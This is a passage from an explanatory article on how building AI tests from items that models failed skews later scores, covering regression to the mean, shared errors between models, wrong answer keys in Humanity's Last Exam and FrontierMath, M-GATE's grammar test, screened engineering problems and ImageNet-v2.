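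The same bias should affect retests of a failure list. If a company makes its next model by training the old base further, that model will tend to keep more of the recorded failures than an equally capable model built on a new base. Switching to a new base can therefore look like a jump in ability. Bartolo and colleagues suggested filtering with several models, which makes a test depend less on the quirks of any one model.

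Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters left a larger share of questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Some questions that defeat every model may have no clear right answer, a problem that using more or stronger filters doesn't solve.

### How far current models share their errors

All the models in these experiments are obsolete. Current models are far more capable and learn from much larger collections of text, so the 12% to 19% from 2020 can't be assumed to apply to them. More recently, Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, reports a correlation of 0.80 between the errors of two runs of the same model, where 1 would mean that both runs missed exactly the same questions. The correlation between different models of similar accuracy was 0.42, or 0.59 on mathematics problems.

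These correlations show how much a failure list should shrink when the next model is different but no better. If two models each miss a share e of the questions, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected success rate of one model on the other's failures is:

(1 − ρ) × (1 − e)

This is the earlier formula for regression to the mean, with an observed value of zero and ρ in place of the reliability.

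*FinGREAT* (2026) reports enough to count the errors shared by two recent models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. They were equally accurate at classifying 483 passages from financial documents. They misclassified 43 passages between them, including 27 that both got wrong, so each made 35 errors. Each model therefore correctly classified 8 of the 35 passages the other got wrong, or 23%. With so few errors, the true rate could be from about 10% to 40%. The correlation between the two models' errors is about 0.75.

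The next table applies the formula to two models that each miss 20% of the questions.

| Comparison | Error correlation | Expected passes on the failure list |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again (Chen) | 0.80 | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (*FinGREAT*) | 0.75 | 20% |
| Similarly accurate models, mathematics (Chen) | 0.59 | 33% |
| Similarly accurate models (Chen) | 0.42 | 46% |

So a list made from single runs might lose between a fifth and nearly half of its failures when an equally good model replaces the original. In the earlier example of two sister models, 62% of the list disappeared, which implies a correlation of only 0.31. That example now seems to overstate the effect of selection.

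None of these pairs is a model and its retrained copy. Models from different companies also differ in design, which should make their errors less alike than those of a model and its successor. But the difference may be small. On a hard test, Chen found a correlation of 0.40 between models from the same company and 0.38 between models from different companies. On an easier mixture, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.46. Those pairs include large and small models, which probably lowers the same-company figures.

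Other measurements depend on what they count. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and found an overlap only about 0.14 above chance, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. It counted only identical wrong answers, and many of the pairs were far from equal in ability. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between different small models' errors in rough numerical estimates. This figure compares the sizes of the errors, so it doesn't fit the formula above.

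Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found signs that errors become more alike as models improve. On one leaderboard, when two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate pairs agreed more often. If more accurate models also tend to miss the same questions, failure lists should shrink less from one model to the next as models improve. But this measure covers only questions that both models missed, so it can't show how often the second model fails. Wrong answer keys could also produce some of the pattern, since good models would agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong.

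Few multiple-choice questions defeat every model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The format is a large part of the reason. Chen gave a large group of models 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, and at least one model got each question right. Without the options, 10 of the 79 defeated every model. Some failures on a multiple-choice test that look specific to one model may therefore be weaknesses that all the models share, because a few of the others guessed correctly.

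## Humanity's Last Exam, a test built from questions that models failed

Bartolo and colleagues suggested filtering questions with several models at once. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), one of the most widely quoted AI tests, does this on a large scale. It has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, on topics such as graph theory, Biblical Hebrew and the tail muscles of hummingbirds. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, organised the exam because leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions, attracted by $500,000 in prizes and the offer of co-authorship.

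### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on the filter panel, the group of models whose failures determined which questions the exam kept. For questions with an image, the panel was OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For text-only questions, about 86% of the exam, it also included OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview.

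About three-quarters of the questions ask for a short, exact answer, and every model on the panel had to get these wrong. The rest are multiple choice, with at least five options. For these, one model was allowed to be right, because it might have guessed. (The main text of the paper gives a slightly different rule, that the models on average had to do worse than random guessing. On a five-option question, one right answer from six models meets that standard, but one from four does not.)

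The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the panel of models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then graded these questions and suggested improvements. The organisers and expert reviewers chose 2,500 of the better ones to make public and kept a private set to check whether models have simply learned the public questions.

Specialists who were trying to defeat the panel of models failed on about four attempts in five. A score near zero on the finished exam therefore understates how well the models could answer the hard questions that experts thought of. Contributors could also change a question and try again. The organisers encouraged this when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, and suggested, for example, changing the number of answer options. Each new attempt gave the panel another chance to answer wrongly, so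 the exam probably contains some questions that the models missed through bad luck.

### The first scores

Phan and colleagues then ran the finished exam on eight models, four of them from the panel.

| Model | On the filter panel | Whole exam | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 4.6% |
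| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | Cannot read images | 8.5% |
| o3-mini | No | Cannot read images | 13.4% |

All four panel models scored above zero on questions chosen because the panel had failed them. Phan and colleagues attribute this to random variation between runs, which makes it an example of regression to the mean. The models may also have already answered a few of these questions correctly during filtering, since a multiple-choice question could be kept even if one model got it right.

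Guessing could produce scores of this size. A model that picked options at random would get up to a fifth of the multiple-choice questions right, or 4.8% of the whole exam. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored less than that. Phan and colleagues warn that small rises near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Going from 2.7% to 4.6%, for example, takes about 48 more right answers, and a model could gain that many by guessing at random on questions where it used to choose a tempting wrong option.

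### Why models outside the panel scored higher

On the text-only questions, the four models outside the panel averaged 7.9%, and the four panel models in the table averaged 4.8%. Selection should produce a gap in this direction because the outside models, like the retrained copies of the reading models, share only some of the mistakes that the filter kept. But the three-point gap also reflects a difference in ability. Three of the four outside models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, while o1 was the only reasoning model among the four panel models.

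The individual scores suggest that selection accounts for the smaller part of the difference between models. Grok 2 wasn't used to filter the questions, yet it scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were. On the text-only questions, o3-mini beat o1 by 18.6% to 7.4% in mathematics and by 15.3% to 6.9% in physics, but o1 was ahead in chemistry and the humanities. The filter should have lowered o1's scores in every subject, so a lead concentrated in mathematics and physics looks more like a difference in ability. This isn't conclusive, because o3-mini may have been weak enough in the humanities to hide the advantage of not being in the filter. Running all eight models on a random sample of the questions from the 70,000 attempts, including those the panel got right, would provide the missing comparison.

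### How a filter collects wrong answer keys

Random variation between runs makes failures look temporary because some disappear on a retest, but errors in the answer key make failures look lasting. When the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing, and so is every better model that follows it. Such a question passes almost any filter that selects questions models fail, and then stays on the list.

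Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 50 of them with wrong keys, and a model solves 90% of the other 950. It fails 95 sound items and all 50 faulty ones, so the failure list holds 145 items. Wrong keys affect 5% of the test but 34% of the list. Even a perfect successor would pass only 95 of the 145, or 66%, and the remaining third would look like a lasting weakness of AI. The problem gets worse as models improve:

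| Share of sound items solved | Real failures | Wrong keys | Wrong keys as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

Repeated testing makes the concentration higher still. It clears the unlucky failures off the list and leaves every wrong key in place.

An error rate of 5% is realistic. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, report that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of mathematics problems, were invalid. After the set was corrected, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second-highest among the models compared. To find such questions, Truong and colleagues assumed that better models should be more likely to get a sound question right, and flagged questions where this pattern failed. On some tests, experts confirmed faults in as many as 84% of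 the flagged questions they checked. The method needs some models to answer correctly, so it would have revealed little about Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025, when nearly every model failed nearly every question.

The exam's reviewers could miss errors because they did not have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. After the release, the organisers invited error reports from the public and recruited students to fully solve a sample of questions. In their final audit of 200 questions, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers. An outside group had suggested that about 30% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health were wrong. Phan and colleagues estimated a disagreement rate of about 18% in those subjects, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to count. They point out that a reviewer may disagree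 with a correct answer after missing a decades-old paper that proves it.

The filter may have created much of this problem. If each of the 70,000 attempts had been a separate question, and the models had always failed questions with wrong answer keys, an error rate of only 3% among the attempts would have become 16% among the 13,000 questions that passed the filter. The true starting rate was probably higher, since many attempts must have been new versions of the same question and the reviewers presumably caught some errors.

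### Correcting the exam

In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues published *HLE-Verified*, a check of all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Outside experts judged each question and its official answer, several leading models tried it eight times, and in-house experts made the decision. Two independent teams proposed corrections that preserved what each question was meant to test.

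Zhai and colleagues then compared models on the original and corrected versions. Accuracy rose by about 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on items where they had changed the question or the official answer. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed items, original | Changed items, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
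| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The 1,143 revisions overstate how many questions were unfit for scoring. Each question comes with an explanation of its answer, and Zhai and colleagues corrected those too, although a faulty explanation doesn't affect a model's score. They left the explanation-only revisions out of the changed items but did not say how many there were. The scores give a rough idea. For most of the models, the gain on the whole exam was about 26% of the gain on the changed items, so the changed items must make up about 26% of the exam, or some 650 questions. That leaves around 500 revisions, more than two-fifths of the total, that concerned only the explanation.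 (The tests covered only text questions, so these numbers are approximate.)

Once corrected, the changed questions were easier for most models than the rest of the exam. GPT-5.2 got 52% of them right, compared with about 40% of the others. Selection on failure would produce this pattern, because models that answer an easy question correctly are marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. One question described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and the official answer placed the damage in the wrong part of the brain. A model that gave the textbook answer, the midbrain, would have been marked wrong.

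The way Zhai and colleagues made the corrections may also have raised the scores. Disagreement between the models and the official answer could prompt experts to recheck a question, and models proposed some of the repairs. Experts would have had less reason to suspect a wrong official answer if the models gave the same one. Experts made the final decisions, but the gain of 7 to 10 points may still be somewhat too high.

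Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, some of them in the team that develops the Qwen models. Any developer benefits if low scores turn out to be caused by errors in the exam. The corrections don't seem to have favoured Alibaba's model, though, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points and four of the six other models in the results gained more.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), a mostly academic team, closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of whether AI can spot mistakes in written reasoning. They found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. With a sample of that size, the true error rate for such questions could be from about 10% to 25%. Their 16% is close to the organisers' 15.4%. The 26% from Zhai and colleagues is higher partly because it includes faults in questions' wording and notation.

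Yeadon and colleagues also dropped some questions that had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one, about metal fatigue, depended on which of two standard values a solver chose for the maximum number of load cycles. On the 79 questions they kept, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right 65% of the time. The answer key had needed correcting for 14 of those questions. If the models did as well on these as on the others, they would have scored only about 53% under the original key.

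### The exam's scores today

Phan and colleagues thought models might plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was only slightly too early. The top score was 48.4% on 12 February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). In summer 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. Artificial Analysis, which runs many AI tests, has since moved the exam to its list of legacy evaluations.

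A rise from 8% to 55% is far too large to come from run-to-run noise or from testing models outside the panel. The questions have been public since early 2025, so some of the rise could reflect memorised answers, but most of it is probably real improvement.

As models improve, errors in the answer key can make up a larger share of the remaining failures. If 15.4% of the official answers are wrong and no model ever matches them, those errors account for about 17% of o1's failures and about 35% of Claude Fable 5's, even though the answer key is the same.

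### FrontierMath, where the errors were more common

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. They are divided into Tiers 1–3 and a harder Tier 4. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to much of the material. Epoch AI initially estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors.

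Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) counted the problems in Tiers 1–3 that any model had ever solved. Across more than 120 runs, the total was 165 out of 290, or 57%. The author, an Epoch AI researcher, also picked ten unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each, on top of the 32 it had already had, but it solved none of them. Allowing for errors in 10% of the problems, which seemed cautious at the time, the article concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach for the models then available.

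This handled run noise carefully, but it could not distinguish a problem that was too hard from one with a wrong answer. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final error rate as 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. In Tiers 1–3, 128 of 300 problems had errors, nearly the same as the number of private problems that no model had solved the previous October (125 of 290). Many of these were probably the same problems, though the similar counts don't prove it, since a model is unlikely to match an incorrect reference answer by chance when that answer is a large number or a complicated expression.

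Scores rose sharply after the corrections. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On the corrected problems it scored 82% and 59%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. If nothing else changed between the two tests, about two-thirds of the model's failures on Tiers 1–3 came from errors in the test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the rankings as similar but the scores as higher across the board. The errors therefore had little effect on comparisons between models, but they would have badly misled anyone who used FrontierMath to judge what AI could not yet do.

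Claude Fable 5 led the corrected version at its release, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. With so few failures left, even rare mistakes in the answer key matter. If the audit missed errors in 2% of the Tier 1–3 problems, those problems would make up about 15% of the model's failures there.

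## Two tests from 2026 that show how their failures were chosen

Humanity's Last Exam has no comparison set, so nobody can tell how much its filter lowered the scores. Two teams in 2026 reported more about how they chose their test items. One also scored the same models on sentences its filter had left out. The other generated new problems of the kinds one model had failed, and ran many of them more than once.

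### Sentences that fooled at least two models

A team at the language company RWS built M-GATE (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), which tests language skills in 30 languages, from English to Dzongkha. One part shows a model a single sentence and asks whether it contains a mistake. For this part, three professional linguists for each language wrote sentences and tried them on a filter panel of five models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. A sentence qualified if at least two of the five misjudged it, either by missing a mistake or by objecting to a correct sentence. In one Finnish example, the word for "to Thailand" has the wrong ending (*Thaimaaseen* instead of *Thaimaahan*), and three of the five models missed the mistake.

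The other two linguists then checked each sentence, and the team removed it if either objected. That left roughly 110 to 140 sentences per language. The team picked 50 with a mistake and 50 without, starting with those that the most panel models got wrong.

| Panel models fooled | Share of valid sentences that the team selected |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| One | 33% |
| Two | 62% |
| Three | 81% |
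| Four or five | 95% |

(The first two rows are odd, because a sentence that fooled fewer than two models should not have qualified at all. The team may have made exceptions, or the counts may come from a later check.)

M-GATE's grammar score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between a model's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a model that is always right and 0 for one that guesses or gives the same answer every time. A model that is always wrong gets −1. If r is the share of faulty sentences that a model flags, and s is the share of correct sentences that it accepts, then on a test with equal numbers of both:

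MCC = (r + s − 1) / √(1 − (r − s)²)

The top model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, flagged 78% of the faulty sentences and accepted 58% of the correct ones, which gives a score of about 0.37. Its published score, averaged over the languages, is 0.36. That corresponds to getting about 68% of verdicts right, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The median score of the 53 models was −0.02, and Qwen3 235B, which was not on the panel, scored −0.34. A score this far below zero is a sign of selection, as were RoBERTa's below-chance results on questions written to make it fail. The linguists had collected sentences on which several models were confidently wrong, and Qwen3 235B made many of the same errors.

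### The same models on the sentences left out

Burkert and colleagues also ran five model configurations on 541 sentences that the linguists had written and checked but that are not in the test.

| Model | MCC, 3,000 selected sentences | MCC, 541 unselected sentences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
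| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.16 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gets about 32% of the selected sentences wrong, compared with about 3% of the others, which seldom fool models. The selected sentences are the most deceptive that linguists could find. They are useful for comparing strong models, which are hard to tell apart on the easier sentences. Claude Fable 5, for example, is far ahead of GPT-5.5 on the selected sentences but level with it on the others. Neither error rate directly measures how often Gemini would miss a mistake in an ordinary letter, though 3% is probably much closer.

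The 541 sentences are not a true comparison set, because Burkert and colleagues included only those that had fooled at most one panel model. A fair sample of the linguists' sentences would have included some that fooled two or more, and the scores would have been lower. As an estimate for everyday writing, however, 0.94 could be too high or too low. The linguists wrote all of these sentences to trick models, and ordinary mistakes may be easier to spot.

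Probably little of the gap would disappear if an equally good model took the test. The panel models ran at temperature 0, which removes most run noise, and the two-model rule screens out many quirks of a single model. Burkert and colleagues tested for the remaining quirks by re-scoring all the models, once for each company with a model on the panel, on the sentences that at least two of the other companies' models had got wrong. Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the other models, DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each, and Google's and OpenAI's hardly changed. These effects are small compared with the gap of 0.58, so most of the gap seems to come from difficulties that many models share, which should persist on a retest.

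The xAI figure is also relevant to what happens when a company replaces a model. It comes entirely from Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, because Grok 4.1 Fast, the xAI model on the panel, was not scored. Both models shared some of Grok 4.1 Fast's weaknesses, so they did worse on sentences chosen with its help than on the others. Phang and colleagues found the same pattern among models with a shared base, and here it appears in commercial models from 2026.

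As in Humanity's Last Exam, wrong answer keys could account for some of the hardest items. The reviewers removed about 17% of the candidates, but they could see the author's label and each other's responses, so their checks were not fully independent. Models got 25 of the 3,000 sentences right in fewer than 5% of runs, and these would be the first to recheck. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.51 on the sentences that two panel models had gotten wrong and −0.03 on those that four or five had gotten wrong. Either real difficulty or wrong labels would produce such a drop.

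### Engineering problems screened on Claude Sonnet 5

*Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) selected whole families of mechanics problems, whereas M-GATE selected single sentences. Yang and Wang wrote programs that generate each family's problems with the same structure but different lengths, loads or speeds. One family is about a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down, and another is about a turbine disk spun fast enough to deform permanently.

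To find hard families of problems, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 three trial problems from each family. They kept a family if the model's answers were off by more than 1% on at least two of the three problems and by more than 5% on at least one. Four families passed, and the researchers dropped another because Sonnet 5 solved it. They added a fifth family after later trials. For the real test, they generated five new problems from each family, using different numbers from those in the trial problems.

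| Family | Sonnet 5, trial problems solved | Sonnet 5, new problems solved | Sonnet 5.5, new problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam with a sinking middle support | At most 1 of 3 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Beam on a bed that only pushes | At most 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Curved strip that snaps through | At most 1 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Spinning disk | At most 1 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Disk shrunk onto a shaft | Added later | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

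In the four families that passed the screen, Sonnet 5 had solved at most 4 of 12 trial problems, or 33%. It then solved 11 of the 20 new ones, or 55%. If the settings were otherwise the same, that rise is regression to the mean, not an improvement in the model. Three trials are a weak screen. A model that solves a family's problems with probability p fails at least two of three trials with probability (1 − p)²(1 + 2p), which is 50% when p is 0.5 and still 10% when p is 0.8. The family about the beam with the sinking support may well have entered the test because of bad luck in its three trials.

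### What fresh items remove, and what they leave

Because the test problems were new, Sonnet 5's bad luck on the trial problems, and any odd response to their particular numbers, did not affect its results. So its score of 13 out of 25 is a fair but rough estimate of how well it does on these five families.

The 52% score isn't a fair estimate for mechanics problems in general, because Yang and Wang picked the families partly for Sonnet 5's weakness. They note that drawing new problems does not undo this choice, and that their results hold only for these five families. If they had kept the rejected family and Sonnet 5 had solved all five new problems in it, the model would have scored 18 out of 30, or 60%. The difference is modest because the screen rejected only one family. A screen that kept only the four families with the worst results out of forty would distort the score much more, however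 many new problems the researchers generated.

The choice of families also biases comparisons between models. Sonnet 5.5 solved 24 of these problems and Sonnet 5 solved 13, a lead of 44 percentage points. Yang and Wang warn that the test favours such a gap because they chose the families based on Sonnet 5's failures. They also had a second set of 52 problems, which were more standard and were chosen for difficulty by a formula that did not use models' answers. Sonnet 5.5 solved all 52 and Sonnet 5 solved at least 45, so the lead was at most 13 points. The two leads are not directly comparable, because the standard problems were easier and Sonnet 5.5 could not score above 52. But anyone who had seen only the screened families could easily have overestimated the progress from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5.

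The same limit applies to the new trick questions that Li and colleagues wrote after the car wash question. These questions can't show how common such traps are in what people ask, because somebody chose that type of trap after models had failed on it.

*Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) describes a remedy that worked on new items from one family but not on another. The problems were physically impossible, with a beam carrying more than its collapse load or a disk spinning faster than its bursting speed, and a model was supposed to reject them. On the original 20 impossible beams, Claude Opus 5 rejected 10 when it had to give one verdict for the whole problem and 14 when it could give a separate verdict for each quantity. Separate verdicts again added four rejections on 20 new beams, but reduced rejections by three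 on 20 new disks. These differences are too small to be statistically significant, but testing only new beams would have made the remedy look more general than it was.

Researchers can also create failures themselves instead of collecting them from models. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied whether small models repeat a command to a software tool after seeing it fail. Gumaan altered correct commands by fixed rules, such as leaving out a required detail, and gave every model the same failed commands. If each model had been tested on its own failures, the tests would have differed, and the larger models would have had harder items because their mistakes are rarer. However, the rules may not produce the mistakes that a particular model would really make.

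### When the reply form decides what counts as a failure

In many of the engineering failures, the model noticed the problem but did not report it properly. In the first study, each of 30 solvable problems had an impossible counterpart. Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 attempts. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw and solved a corrected version, but still marked the original as "solved".

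A small change to the reply form removed nearly all such failures. Yang and Wang replaced the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, compared with 12 in a run with the old form over the same period. Likewise, in the second study, Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 new impossible designs when it had to give one verdict on a full answer, but rejected all 40 when asked only whether the load or speed was possible.

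A retest therefore has to repeat the reply form as well as the question. If a tester changes the form between two models, a long list of failures can disappear for that reason alone. The new form also lowered the number of possible problems Sonnet 5.5 solved, from 29 of 30 without it to 25 with it, and a tester who reran only the failures would miss that drop.

### Running the same problems again

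In the second study's main test, Opus 5 correctly rejected 9 of the 18 impossible disks and failed on the other 9. When Yang and Wang repeated the test about nine days later with the ordinary reply form, it correctly rejected 13 of the 18. At least four of the nine recorded failures had therefore become successes under the same model name.

Opus 5 rejected 1, 3 and 0 of the 20 impossible beams in three separate runs. It failed nearly every item each time, so the list of failures could hardly change. If a model fails 19 of 20 items in each of two runs, at least 18 of those items must be the same. With 9 failures out of 18 in each run, the two lists could be identical or have no items in common, even though the score is the same.

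Retest results can also shift for reasons unrelated to individual items. In the first study, Yang and Wang ran Opus 5 three times on the 30 impossible problems, and it rejected 23, 26 and 29. In a repeat begun about a day after the first round, it rejected 12. Chance acting separately on each problem can't explain that drop, because with a true rate of 26 in 30, the count would have a standard deviation of less than two. Something must have affected many replies at once, perhaps a change in the model Anthropic was serving, although the prompts and the reported model name were the same. Yang and Wang could not establish the cause.

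That drop undid a result that had looked secure. Yang and Wang had specified the comparison between Opus 5 and its predecessor Opus 4.8 in advance and tested it on 21 newly generated pairs. Opus 5 rejected 15 impossible problems that Opus 4.8 accepted, while Opus 4.8 rejected one that Opus 5 accepted, a split that chance would rarely produce. In the repeat, the split was 2 to 0. Using new problems and planning the comparison in advance had protected it against a favourable choice of problems, but not against a shift that affected a whole batch of replies.

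### A steady failure rate with a changing list

A model can fail at the same rate on a retest but fail a different set of items, as in the earlier example of 1,000 items. Something similar happens with real models.

Among the new beams and disks, Opus 5 rejected 19 of the 40 impossible designs when it gave one verdict per problem and 20 when it gave separate verdicts. Although the totals are almost equal, at least seven designs got a different result, because Opus 5 rejected four more beams and three fewer disks when it gave separate verdicts. This isn't a pure retest, since the reply form also changed.

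In a larger test, M-GATE, Burkert and colleagues compared models' grammar verdicts at temperature 0 with the average of three runs at the default temperature, using 600 sentences in six languages. Grok 4.3's accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. They concluded that the two settings were equivalent for this model, which is correct as far as accuracy goes.

The published margin of error implies that at least a quarter of Grok 4.3's default verdicts, on average, disagreed with its verdict at temperature 0. Accuracy differed by only 0.1 points because gains and losses cancelled almost exactly. The calculation uses a difference for each sentence: the share of default runs that were right, minus 1 if the temperature 0 verdict was right or 0 if it was wrong. The size of this difference is the share of default runs that disagreed with the temperature 0 verdict. The 90% interval for the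 average difference was about 3.35 points either side, which implies a standard deviation of 0.0335 / 1.645 × √600, or about 0.50, and so an average squared difference of about 0.25. Since no difference can be larger than 1, the average size must be at least as large as the average square. For GPT-5.4, whose accuracy also differed by 0.1 points, the same calculation gives at least 11%.

The sentences in M-GATE probably exaggerate this instability, because the linguists looked for cases that mislead models, and a model's answer changes more often when yes and no are about equally likely. But lists of known failures also tend to consist of such cases.

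A single run can also miss failures. GPT-6-Sol failed only 2 of the 25 solvable engineering problems on its first run. Over three runs, it solved 16 every time and 24 at least once, so it failed nine at least once. A developer who fixed only the two failures from the first run would have missed the other seven.

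## ImageNet-v2, where noisy selection made a failure look larger

Noisy selection can distort a comparison even when model failures play no part in choosing the items. In the best-documented case, researchers chose new test images by how many people approved their labels, and errors in that measure made a drop in accuracy look much larger.

### A new test set, built like the old one

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and in its standard test, models sort images into 1,000 classes such as "goldfish" or "throne". For years researchers compared image classifiers on the same 50,000 test images, and by 2018 the best model got 83% of them right. People had tuned their models against those images for so long that the scores might have been too high. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set of 10,000 images, now usually called ImageNet-v2, following the original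 procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, which Recht and colleagues equated to about five years of progress. The ranking hardly changed, and the newest models lost slightly less than older ones. If tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the models could not generalise to images slightly harder than the old ones.

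The researchers had tried to make the two sets equally hard. They took candidate images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, as in the original procedure. At least ten paid online workers saw each candidate in a grid of 48 images and ticked the ones that showed a given class, such as goldfish. The share of workers who ticked an image is its selection frequency. The grids also included some of the original test images, so the researchers could estimate their selection frequencies too. They then matched the two sets class by class. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures would come from that range. The new set ended up with an average selection frequency of 0.73, against 0.71 for the old one, so it looked slightly easier.

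Recht and colleagues knew how much this measure mattered because they had built two other versions from the same candidates. Accuracy was 3.2 points below the original on the version limited to images with a frequency of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points above it on the version made of the ten most widely approved images in each class. A small error in the matching could therefore change the result a lot.

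### Why a matched image was usually a harder one

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found such an error. Ten workers' answers give only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would accept an image. An image that 70% of all workers would accept has about a 15% chance of being accepted by at least nine out of ten.

The errors did not cancel out, because the original images came from a better pool. Unlike the Flickr candidates, they had already passed a round of human screening years earlier. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be luck for a Flickr candidate than for an original image. When an old and a new image had the same measured frequency, the new one usually had a lower true frequency, which made it harder for models too.

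Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and the coins in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that match the rigged ones by landing heads all ten times, about one in a thousand. The two groups now have identical records, but in another ten flips the chosen fair coins will land heads only about half the time.

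They also worked out the size of the effect in a simplified model. It describes true selection frequencies with beta distributions, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The candidate pool follows Beta(α, β), and the original images follow Beta(α + 1, β), which is somewhat higher. If n annotators judge each image, the true frequencies in the matched set follow this mixture:

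n / (n + α + β) × original distribution + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × pool distribution

With n = 10 and α = β = 2, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14. The matched set then behaves as if 71% of it had the quality of the original images and 29% came straight from the unfiltered pool. The original images have an average true frequency of 0.60 and the pool has 0.50, so the matched set averages 0.57 when it should average 0.60. (The weight n / (n + α + β) is the reliability of an n-person score within the pool, so this is the earlier formula for regression to the mean in another form.)

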